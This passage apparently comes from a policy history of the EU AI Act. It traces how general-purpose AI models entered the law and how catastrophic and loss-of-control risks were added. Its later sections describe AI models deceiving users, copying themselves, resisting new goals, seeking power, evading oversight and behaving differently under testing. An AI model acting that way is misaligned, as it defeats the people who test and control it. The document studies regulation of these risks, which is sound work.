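Under the treaties, an EU measure may not go further than its aim requires. The Commission's own aim also favoured a short list of regulated uses. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) describes a twofold objective of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of "certain uses". Tudorache estimated in the CSIS interview that 80 to 90 per cent of all AI would remain unregulated.

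The Commission was worried about Europe falling behind in AI. According to the impact assessment, Europe had only 3 of the world's 25 leading AI clusters, and a third as many AI companies per million employees as the United States. The Commission listed six problems the law should solve, and only two were about harm, one to safety and one to fundamental rights. The others were weak enforcement powers, legal uncertainty for companies, public mistrust that would slow the development of AI, and differing national rules.

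Mistrust of AI connects the economic aim with the choice of risks. In the second part of Spence's interview, Mazzini said that the dominant thinking at the time was that people are more likely to adopt trustworthy AI. The possibility that companies might leave Europe because of the law came up only in passing. A law meant to make people comfortable with AI should deal with what makes them uncomfortable. In 2021 someone might well have refused to use an AI product because it could discriminate or invade their privacy, but few people would have refused because a future system might escape human control. A rule on loss of control would have done little to increase adoption, and might have alarmed people who had never considered the possibility.

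Of the six explanations, only this one treats the emphasis on harm to individuals as something the Commission wanted. The others mostly describe limits on what officials could do or see. This explanation also fits the Commission's habit of presenting trust as a competitive advantage for Europe.

Proportionality, however, is a weak argument against regulating general-purpose models, because it limits the total burden of a law but does not determine which companies should carry it. In 2021 only a few companies could train a model like GPT-3, and most of them were large or had large partners. Duties for these companies would have applied to almost no European AI firms, and would have spared the firms that built on such models some of the compliance work.

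### The Digital Services Act

In December 2020, four months before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed a very different law, the Digital Services Act. It would cover online services that carry or store other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces. Vestager was one of its main sponsors, and its legal basis was Article 114, as it was for most of the AI Act.

The strictest rules in the proposed Digital Services Act were for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these platforms would have to assess any significant "systemic risks" from how their service worked and how people used it. The proposal named three kinds: the spread of illegal content, harm to certain fundamental rights (including privacy and free expression), and manipulation of the service that could damage public health, public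 debate, elections or public security. The platforms would then have to reduce the risks they found and pay for an independent audit every year.

These duties were binding, and they applied to a platform because of its size, whatever its intended purpose. The platform had to look for dangers itself, including some that threatened society more than any identifiable person. If the Commission had written similar rules for AI models, OpenAI might have had to search GPT-3 for dangerous capabilities and report what it found.

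The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act described the "due diligence obligations" in the proposed Digital Services Act, including rules on the transparency and accountability of online platforms' algorithms. But the Digital Services Act would not have covered models like GPT-3, because in 2021 GPT-3 was a service that generated text for other companies' programs, not a platform for the public's posts.

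The comparison has limits. The Digital Services Act used "systemic" for risks that had all made headlines, from election interference to false claims about Covid-19, and did not use it to mean catastrophic. The number of users was also a convenient measure of a platform's importance. A general-purpose model reaches people through other companies' products, so its developer may not know how many people use it. The Commission would have needed another measure, such as the computing power used in training, which Belfield and colleagues had asked it to record for high-risk systems.

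### The British and Chinese texts

The British government wrote about long-term risk far more openly. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from what people want. The strategy also mentioned risks from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself" and cited *Human Compatible*, Russell's book about keeping AI under human control, in its notes.

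The strategy committed the Office for AI, a government unit, to coordinating work across departments to assess long-term AI safety and risks. It also committed the government to working with national security officials, the defence ministry and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Neither commitment imposed any duty on developers.

The UK Government took AGI seriously, but for companies it preferred to regulate uses of AI, much as the EU did. It left AI to the regulators of each sector, arguing that the details would always have to be settled "at the level of individual harms and use cases". It promised to review that policy, but none of the options it listed was a rule for powerful models.

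The Chinese text, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019, came from scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance were among the endorsers. Under the heading of long-term planning, the drafters encouraged "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, and wanted people to consider strategic designs that would keep AI beneficial in the future.

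The drafters offered all this "as an initiative", so it bound nobody. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) observed that the text lacked concrete steps for implementation. It still found the text more substantial than the OECD's newly published principles, which it called bland and similar to almost every other government document on AI. The OECD was the Commission's point of reference. Mazzini told Brave that the draft Act's definition of AI largely followed the OECD's because the United States, Canada and Japan had also accepted it.

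The Commission's expert group proposed research into long-term risks in December 2018 and dropped the proposal in April 2019. Less than seven weeks later, the Chinese scientists published a very similar recommendation in the Beijing text. Both groups had access to much the same research, so the state of knowledge in 2019 did not force the Europeans to leave out long-term risks.

### Which explanations the comparison supports

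The Digital Services Act counts most against the explanation that the Commission's legal powers were too limited. Under the same treaty article, the Commission had just proposed that large companies look for dangers to public health and public security. The Act also counts against proportionality as a reason to leave out developers like OpenAI, since the Commission had accepted heavy duties for a few large companies. Industry pressure looks less decisive too, because the platform rules were aimed at companies such as Google and Facebook, which had far more money for lobbying than OpenAI had in 2020.

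For general-purpose models, the best remaining explanation is the product safety tradition, together with the belief that an AI system normally has one purpose. The Commission treated a platform as a service with influence over millions of people, and an AI system as a product with a manufacturer and a use. GPT-3 had features of both, but officials working on the AI Act naturally grouped it with products, and then treated it as a component of one. Mazzini's account directly supports this explanation, though hindsight may have shaped it.

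These texts make it more plausible that rules on catastrophe were missing because no such harm had been documented. The platform proposal would have imposed duties for dangers that people had already seen, while the British and Chinese texts called for research, assessment or planning for a danger that nobody had seen. Three texts are a small sample, and two were never meant to be laws, but they suggest that the EU was not unusual in 2021 in having no binding rule on loss of control.

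The EU was more unusual in not mentioning AGI. A strategy can easily mention a remote danger, yet the Commission's 2018 strategy left AGI out. The division among its experts probably mattered more here than any general belief about AI. Zeng led the drafting of a text that sympathetic institutions could then endorse, whereas the European group had to find words that 52 members could accept. Unlike the Commission, Britain also had its own security services, to which it could give the problem, and was home to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied catastrophic risk. After Britain left the EU in January 2020, these institutes were writing to Brussels from outside the EU.

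But the Commission could have taken the first of the British steps without new legal powers. It already funded AI research, and the engineers at its Joint Research Centre who explained the technology to Mazzini could also have assessed where it was heading.

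## How did general-purpose models enter the draft law between late 2021 and 2023?

General-purpose AI first got its own article in the draft AI Act in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that article exempted general-purpose systems from the law. National governments replaced the exemption with duties in 2022. The Parliament wrote rules for the underlying models in June 2023, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on two levels of duties, one for all general-purpose models and a stricter one for the most capable. Catastrophic risk entered the negotiators' texts on these models only in the last two months of bargaining, partly in wording that governments had already agreed elsewhere.

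### The Slovenian exemption

In the second half of 2021, Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency, which drafts the compromise texts that governments negotiate. It asked for written comments on the first 29 articles of the Commission's draft, and 18 governments replied. Belgium, in comments headed *Artificial intelligence act*, pointed out that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses". On liability, it asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier should be responsible for lowering a risk. It also asked whether companies could settle this by contract, and warned that this could leave the user with all the responsibility.

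In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), the presidency wrote that when a company builds general-purpose AI into another system, the provider of the general-purpose AI may have little or no influence over whether the resulting system complies with the law. This was true of OpenAI, which did not run its customers' businesses, but those customers also had no influence over how OpenAI trained GPT-3. To address the customers' lack of influence, the presidency offered only a recital asking providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate "as appropriate", much as the Commission had done.

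Slovenia's solution was a new Article 52a. Selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself bring that system under the law. A company would become a provider only if it sold, used or integrated such a system for a purpose that the law covered. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) described general-purpose systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. This definition put speech recognition software, which does one thing for many customers, in the same category as GPT-3, which could do many things, including some its developer had not planned.

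Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* interpreted the presidency's text as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law's scope, which fits the wording. The practical change was small because OpenAI would have had hardly any duties under the Commission's draft anyway, but the presidency had turned an omission into an explicit exemption. Read literally, Article 52a also exempted these systems from national authorities' power to investigate any dangerous AI system, though the presidency may not have intended this.

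The article did close one loophole by making it clear that an employer who pasted job applications into GPT-3 and asked for a ranking would be the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have had to meet requirements that only OpenAI could meet in full.

The presidency also added "generative AI systems", which produce text, video or images, to the recital on the definition of AI. So officials in the Council were thinking about this technology a year before ChatGPT made it famous.

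### France replaces the exemption with duties

Many governments commented on Article 52a, and members of several parliamentary committees proposed changes to it or their own rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be treated as providers with their own duties. Under its proposal, they would have to make their systems accurate, robust and secure, meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible, assess foreseeable misuse, and keep looking for new risks after sale. An outside body would check each system before it went on the market.

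Much of the institute's case was economic. It expected hundreds of European companies to build products on a few systems, most of them American. It argued that assessing each underlying system once would cost less than hundreds of assessments by companies that could not inspect it. The institute borrowed part of this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI co-founder Virginia Dignum had reportedly threatened in 2019 to leave the Commission's expert group over its passage on long-term risks. People could want rules for general-purpose AI without sharing the institute's concern about human extinction. The institute's paper discussed bias, leaks of personal data and surprising behaviour, and did not mention that concern.

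France took over the presidency in January 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), which France proposed on 13 May, would replace Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. A general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, or as a component of a high-risk system, would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. It could check its own compliance without an outside body.

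All this applied even if the provider supplied only a pre-trained model for others to adapt, a point the Commission's draft had left unclear. The provider also had to give other companies the information they needed to comply. The small firm that turned GPT-3 into a recruitment tool would no longer have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill to get that information.

France had broken with the principle of intended purpose. For general-purpose systems, every reference to intended purpose in the requirements would now mean possible high-risk use. But France kept the Commission's list of high-risk uses, so the duties still concerned areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. OpenAI would have had to consider whether GPT-3 might treat job applicants unfairly, but not whether it could help someone make a poison, because no listed use covered that. France also left out the requirements on logging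 and human oversight, and human oversight was the closest the Commission's draft came to addressing loss of control.

Providers could avoid the duties in Article 4b by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Every developer of a popular model can expect some customers to misuse it, so an authority that read this condition strictly could have rejected almost any exclusion, while a lenient one could have let every developer avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its instructions.

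France also exempted small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law generally have fewer than 250 employees. The exemption would have helped European start-ups. But a small team with enough rented computers can train a powerful model, so a company's number of employees is a poor guide to how much damage its model can do.

### The Council's position and the first lobbying

The Czech Republic held the presidency next and had to find a version that every government could accept. By September 2022 it was proposing a larger role for the Commission in setting the requirements for general-purpose systems (Agence Europe, *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action*), and two months later it had a text.

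In the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the Czech presidency extended all the high-risk requirements, including the rules on logs and human oversight that France had left out, to general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses. But the requirements would apply only through an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that national officials vote on, which the Commission would have to adopt within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The Commission would consult companies and others, study the likely effects, and adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible. The presidency told governments that they would "keep the final say".

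Governments could accept that general-purpose AI needed rules without deciding what those rules were. This made agreement easier, but it also meant nobody could tell how strict the law would be.

In other respects, the Council's changes made the draft law less suited to addressing large-scale risk. The Council excluded all AI research and development, so the law would not have covered a company that lost control of an experimental model before release. It also removed near misses from the definition of a serious incident, although learning from them is especially useful for preventing catastrophes.

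The national ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022 and sent it to the ministers, who adopted it on 6 December. The Council's position was not a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, after the ambassadors had approved the text.

Companies had also begun to lobby on the subject before then. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, which *Time* magazine published in June 2023. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers might use it for high-risk purposes, and objected to wording that could put all general-purpose systems in the high-risk category. *Time* also reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose a high-risk use rather than on those that built the underlying system. The Commission's original draft had divided the duties this way, which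 suited the largest developers.

Industry associations used the same argument in public. Bitkom's *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (14 December 2022) opposed any inclusion of general-purpose AI because it "undermines the risk-based approach". Bitkom represents more than 2,000 companies in the German digital economy, including nearly all the large global ones. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' association, also objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of the law.

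Bitkom also proposed fallback amendments. One would have let a developer pass its duties to a customer by written agreement, the outcome Belgium had worried about a year earlier. Another would have made a developer's exclusion of high-risk uses invalid only if the developer was promoting its system for such uses. Under that amendment, OpenAI could have expected misuse and still avoided the duties.

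Some opposition came from outside industry. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) supported a duty to give information to companies further down the chain. But the organisation, which promotes the free sharing of creative work, feared that heavier requirements would leave AI development to a few rich companies. Developers of open-source systems, which anyone may download and change, had even less control over how others used them. This objection was stronger than Bitkom's, because a developer that has released its model's parameters cannot stop a particular customer from using the model.

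Neither Bitkom nor Creative Commons mentioned ChatGPT in these comments, although it had been out for two weeks. Creative Commons gave GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion as examples. Both organisations were continuing an argument that had started before ChatGPT.

### The Parliament regulates the model

The Parliament had planned for its two lead committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They did not agree on their text until 11 May, partly because members were still arguing over general-purpose AI. By then ChatGPT had gained perhaps 100 million users and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much more capable model.

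In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. On 17 April a dozen members of the Parliament, including Benifei and Tudorache, replied with an open letter. They found some of the institute's statements alarmist, but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act, and asked von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to call a summit.

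Members of the Parliament had already been proposing amendments on general-purpose AI for about a year when the letter appeared. The letter prompted two leading negotiators to respond publicly to a warning about loss of control, which nobody had managed to bring about during the drafting of the original proposal.

The rules they promised became Article 28b. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called them perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Artificial intelligence act*.

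Article 28b applied to foundation models, a term the Parliament took from the Stanford researchers. Before releasing one, a provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to involve independent experts where appropriate and document any risks it could not remove. It also had to check its training data, limit energy use, write instructions for companies that built on the model, and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

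These duties applied whether or not a model had a possible high-risk use, so OpenAI could not have avoided them by restricting its customers. The Parliament had departed further from the Commission's original design than France, which had checked a system's possible uses against the list of high-risk uses. The Parliament instead required developers to look for risks in the model itself.

Article 28b also required appropriate levels of "corrigibility", which the Parliament did not define. AI safety researchers use the word for a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off, but engineers might take it to mean that a model's faults can be repaired. The text also defined a "large training run" as one that needs computing power above a very high threshold, and asked a new AI Office to suggest the threshold and keep a record of such runs. No duty depended on the threshold, so everyone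 who released a foundation model had the same obligations, whether it was a university's small language model or GPT-4.

Companies reacted quickly. In late May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told journalists in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark two days later. On 30 June, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, warned in a letter that the Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness. One of the letter's organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a new developer of language models in Paris. He was still minister when the French presidency proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022.

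Civil society groups argued against exempting general-purpose AI. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organisations, including the AI Now Institute in New York, published a paper making that case. They focused on bias, privacy and the power of large companies, and argued that a disclaimer should not release a developer from responsibility. Many of them distrusted talk of human extinction, but they wanted to impose duties on the same companies as the Future of Life Institute did.

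### Two tiers

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle most EU laws in closed negotiations called trilogues. Trilogues on the AI Act began on the evening of the Parliament's vote. The Council's text was about systems with possible high-risk uses, while the Parliament's was about models.

On 17 October 2023, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) set out a proposal for combining them from Spain, which by then held the presidency. All providers of foundation models would document their models, test them and inform their customers. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks and let outside testers approved by the new AI Office try to make the models behave badly, a method known as red-teaming. The Office could order audits and, as a last resort, suspend a model.

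A model would count as very capable if its abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not be fully understood. Since nobody could measure this directly, Spain suggested using the computing power spent on training as a proxy. A provider whose model passed the threshold could try to show that it did not belong in the stricter tier, and the Office could add a model below the threshold if scientists warned about it. Unlike an intended purpose, training compute did not depend on how the provider described the model.

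The presidency also wanted extra duties for general-purpose systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million other users. The 45 million figure came from the Digital Services Act, which the Commission had not used as a template in 2021.

In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. In a short joint paper, which the press obtained around 18 November, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model and its limits, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lay in the application of AI and not in the technology. Vestager had explained the draft in a similar way in 2021, when there was no proposal to regulate models, but the governments were now using the principle to oppose one.

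The three governments had probably changed their minds for reasons of industrial policy. France had led the Council towards duties for developers in May 2022, when it had no well-known developer of large language models to protect. By November 2023 it had Mistral. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that had just announced about $500 million in funding from backers including SAP and Bosch. Both companies argued against binding rules for models. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, wrote that the law should concern product safety, and compared models to programming languages, which nobody regulates. The evidence for lobbying is much better here than for the original omission, because there are public statements, known advisers and a change of position to explain. But the governments may also have believed their own argument, which the EU had been making for years.

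Small businesses were divided. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, asked negotiators to keep duties for the largest models, because members that built products such as recruitment tools on other companies' models would otherwise bear the costs of defects in those models.

On 28 November the presidency sent governments a new draft with a second note from the Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The note described the duties as "very limited". The new draft dropped compulsory outside testing and regular audits. In a concession to France, Germany and Italy, it also let developers show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. But it kept the two tiers, and the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents were binding. A company that did not follow the code would have to prove that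 it complied in some other way.

Agence Europe reported in *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* that the three still did not support Spain's approach when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December. The last trilogue began on 6 December. A draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), was stricter than the November one in several ways. Its computing threshold was ten times lower, so it probably covered GPT-4. Providers in the upper tier had to evaluate their models and test them against attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Open-source developers were exempt from many duties unless their models posed a systemic risk.

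The November text required providers to deal with risks from selling or using a model, and the December text added risks from its "development". The added word could cover a loss of control during training, which the Commission's original draft had hardly addressed.

The negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December, after three days of talks. It kept the two tiers, with transparency duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. The governments approved the final text unanimously in February 2024.

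### When catastrophic risk entered

General-purpose AI had been in the drafts for nearly two years before the negotiators connected it in their texts with large-scale harm to life.

| Text | Large-scale harm in the rules on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Slovenian text, November 2021 | None |
| French text, May 2022 | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | None |
| Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, besides health, safety and rights |
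| Spanish note, 17 October 2023 | "Risk to life or public health at large", and massive disinformation |
| Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Harm to "the society as a whole", including national security and public health |
| Draft of 6 December 2023 | Major accidents, weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and models that copy themselves |

The Parliament's list could cover a catastrophe but did not mention one. The Spanish note was more direct. It came two weeks before the American executive order and the British summit, so the idea of systemic risk to life cannot have come from either event. The open letters are more plausible influences. On 30 May 2023, between the committee vote and the vote of the full Parliament, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, the heads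 of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of researchers signed it.

Von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual address to the Parliament on 13 September 2023. The Commission had left AGI out of its 2018 strategy, but its president was now repeating a warning about extinction to the people negotiating the law. No document shows that this prompted the Spanish officials' note, but after the speech they no longer risked looking eccentric by writing about risks to life.

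Other governments' texts had a clearer influence on the details. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Spain had proposed a threshold in its October note without giving a figure, but its draft of 28 November used 10^26.

On 1 November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the same words appear in a recital in the draft of 6 December. The recital also lists other risks, most of them taken almost word for word from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, had published on 30 October. These include lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the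 discovery of software flaws for use in cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models "making copies of themselves".

The list can be traced back even further, to July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models for almost the same dangers. The draft law therefore took its description of catastrophic risk partly from the companies it would regulate. This made the wording hard for the companies to oppose, and negotiators did not have to repeat the argument that had split the Commission's expert group in 2019. The negotiators attributed the list to "international approaches", in which the EU had taken part through the G7 and by signing the Bletchley declaration.

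The list was in a recital, so it created no duties by itself. But an article in the draft required providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the recital set out what they and the regulators should look for. Loss of control was one of many risks on the list, along with discrimination and disinformation.

### Did ChatGPT break the draft?

The Council put rules for general-purpose models in its draft of the AI Act in May 2022 and agreed on its final version before ChatGPT's public release. OpenAI lobbied that September against including general-purpose systems in the high-risk category. GPT-3 had already exposed the problem such models posed, and researchers had told the Commission about it as early as 2020. These events contradict much of the common account, which holds that ChatGPT upended a nearly finished Commission draft and forced lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose models.

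Without ChatGPT, the final law would probably still have addressed general-purpose AI. The Council's position would have required developers to meet an adapted form of the requirements for high-risk systems, with the Commission and national officials settling the dates and terms later. These duties could have been weak, and they would have remained tied to uses such as recruitment and credit.

ChatGPT raised the political importance of the subject. Members of the Parliament and their voters could try the technology themselves. Heads of government took up a question that technical working groups had handled, which made strong rules easier to propose but also gave the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha powerful defenders. During this period, the Parliament decided to regulate models directly, though some members had wanted duties for developers earlier.

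For catastrophic risk, the common account is more accurate. None of the Council's three texts written before ChatGPT's release connected general-purpose AI with large-scale harm, but an agreement reached within thirteen months of the release made systemic risk a legal category. ChatGPT's influence is hard to separate from that of GPT-4, the open letters and the Bletchley summit, because ChatGPT's success helped bring about much of what followed.

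## What does the final law still owe to the original design?

The final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is largely the Commission's 2021 draft with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The Act keeps the draft's four levels of risk, and a system is still high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose. Annex III still has eight areas, and the Commission can still add a new use only if it belongs to one of them. Software that gives advice on chemical synthesis still falls outside the list.

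The rules for models in Chapter V apply whatever a model is for. But they use the older vocabulary of providers, markets and products, which causes several gaps in the final law.

### Two tiers of models

A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and become part of many different systems. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51*, applies however the provider places the model on the market. It therefore covers downloadable parameters as well as online services, which was unclear in the 2021 draft. It excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

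Generality is hard to measure. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the legislators suggested in a recital that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission later chose training compute as the measure. Its draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 arithmetic operations, and the final version raised it to 10^23, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

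This test is only indicative. Under the guidelines, for example, a model that passes the 10^23 threshold but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. Slovenia's 2021 text had put speech recognition and GPT-3 in the same category. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The stricter tier is for models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. A provider must notify the Commission within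 two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, but must provide evidence about the model.

The definition of systemic risk owes more to the original design. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread along the value chain, the series of firms between the model's developer and the final user. Any serious disaster would affect the market, so the market condition is easy to meet. Market impact is still an odd way to describe a catastrophe, and it appears in the definition because the law is based on the EU's power to regulate the internal market.

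Providers in both tiers must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties, but only if their models pose no systemic risk.

Under Article 55, providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on. These duties apply whether or not a model is used for a purpose the law lists as high-risk.

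Recital 110, rather than Article 55, names the dangers that providers should look for. Negotiators had taken its list largely from the G7 and the Bletchley declaration, and it includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as problems of control. The recital adds that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and depend on factors such as its autonomy and access to tools. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The Act does not mention human extinction, although von der Leyen had quoted a warning about it to the Parliament three months before the deal.

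### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2020 letter asking the Commission to prepare for more general systems.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks for each model with systemic risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The Code defines loss of control much as AI safety researchers do, and lists deception, self-replication, resistance to new goals and the pursuit of power among its possible causes. Häggström had described most of these causes to the Parliament in 2017, and the Commission's expert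 group had cut its own explanation of the problem in 2019.

A company that signs must work out how its model could escape control, then test the model for the abilities it would need, such as evading oversight or copying itself. It must also check what the model tends to do, because a model that can deceive its users may not be inclined to. The company compares the results with risk levels it defined beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again before proceeding with development, release or use. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report, and in most cases it must let independent evaluators test the model.

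The security measures also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat and call for companies to prevent it from copying its own parameters out of their systems.

These requirements go far beyond a stop button. Their main weakness is that each company chooses the level of risk it will accept, though it must justify that choice to the AI Office. Tests for deception are also less conclusive than tests of skill, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

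Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds everyone in the upper tier. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers can rely on an approved code until the EU has a harmonised standard, and those who follow neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. More than two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had argued against binding rules for models in 2023, were also on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

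### GPT-3 under the final Act

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

OpenAI reports that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations. That is about three times the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, and GPT-3 generates text, so it would almost certainly count as one. But the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk is about 32 times higher than GPT-3's figure.

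If OpenAI launched GPT-3 in Europe now, it would have to document the model, inform its customers, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training text. The 2021 draft would have imposed none of these duties. OpenAI would still not have to test whether GPT-3 could help someone make a poison, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

Under today's law, the Commission could have put GPT-3 in the upper tier in May 2020, even though its training compute was below the threshold. High-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models, and GPT-3 was then one of them. The same model can therefore count as a systemic risk one year and an ordinary product a few years later, with no change in what it can do. This makes sense if the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, but less sense for a fixed danger such as help with a known poison,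 which does not shrink when a better model comes out.

The small firm that turns GPT-3 into a tool for ranking job applicants is better off under the final law. It is still the provider of a high-risk system, but OpenAI must now tell it what the model can and cannot do and where the training data came from. If OpenAI does not, the firm can complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Article 10 now requires training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", which is more realistic, and a breach no longer carries the highest fines.

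The firm also does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model by training GPT-3 further. Under the guidelines, it would do so only if the extra training used more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-3, that threshold is about 1.05 × 10^23 operations. Training the whole model on 100 million tokens of job applications would take about 1.05 × 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

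Article 25 closes the gap for the recruiter who pastes applications into GPT-3 and asks for a ranking. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk is now its provider, in this case the recruiter's employer. The original provider must normally help the new one with information and technical access, but not if it clearly ruled out such a change. A line in OpenAI's terms of use could therefore still leave the employer without the help it needs.

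### Models that stay inside the company

Chapter V gives duties to a "provider", who by definition places a model on the market. Regulating at the first sale makes sense for a toaster, which is unlikely to harm customers before they can buy it. But a very capable model can do damage before it reaches the market, for example if someone steals its parameters or if it breaks into other computers during a test.

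In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a model might be more dangerous than any model on sale and still have no provider as the law defines the term.

The Commission reads the law broadly enough to cover some internal use. According to its FAQ, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory whose secret model writes most of the code for its public chatbot might meet the first condition. A laboratory that uses the model only for research into better models probably would not, although many safety researchers would worry more about that use.

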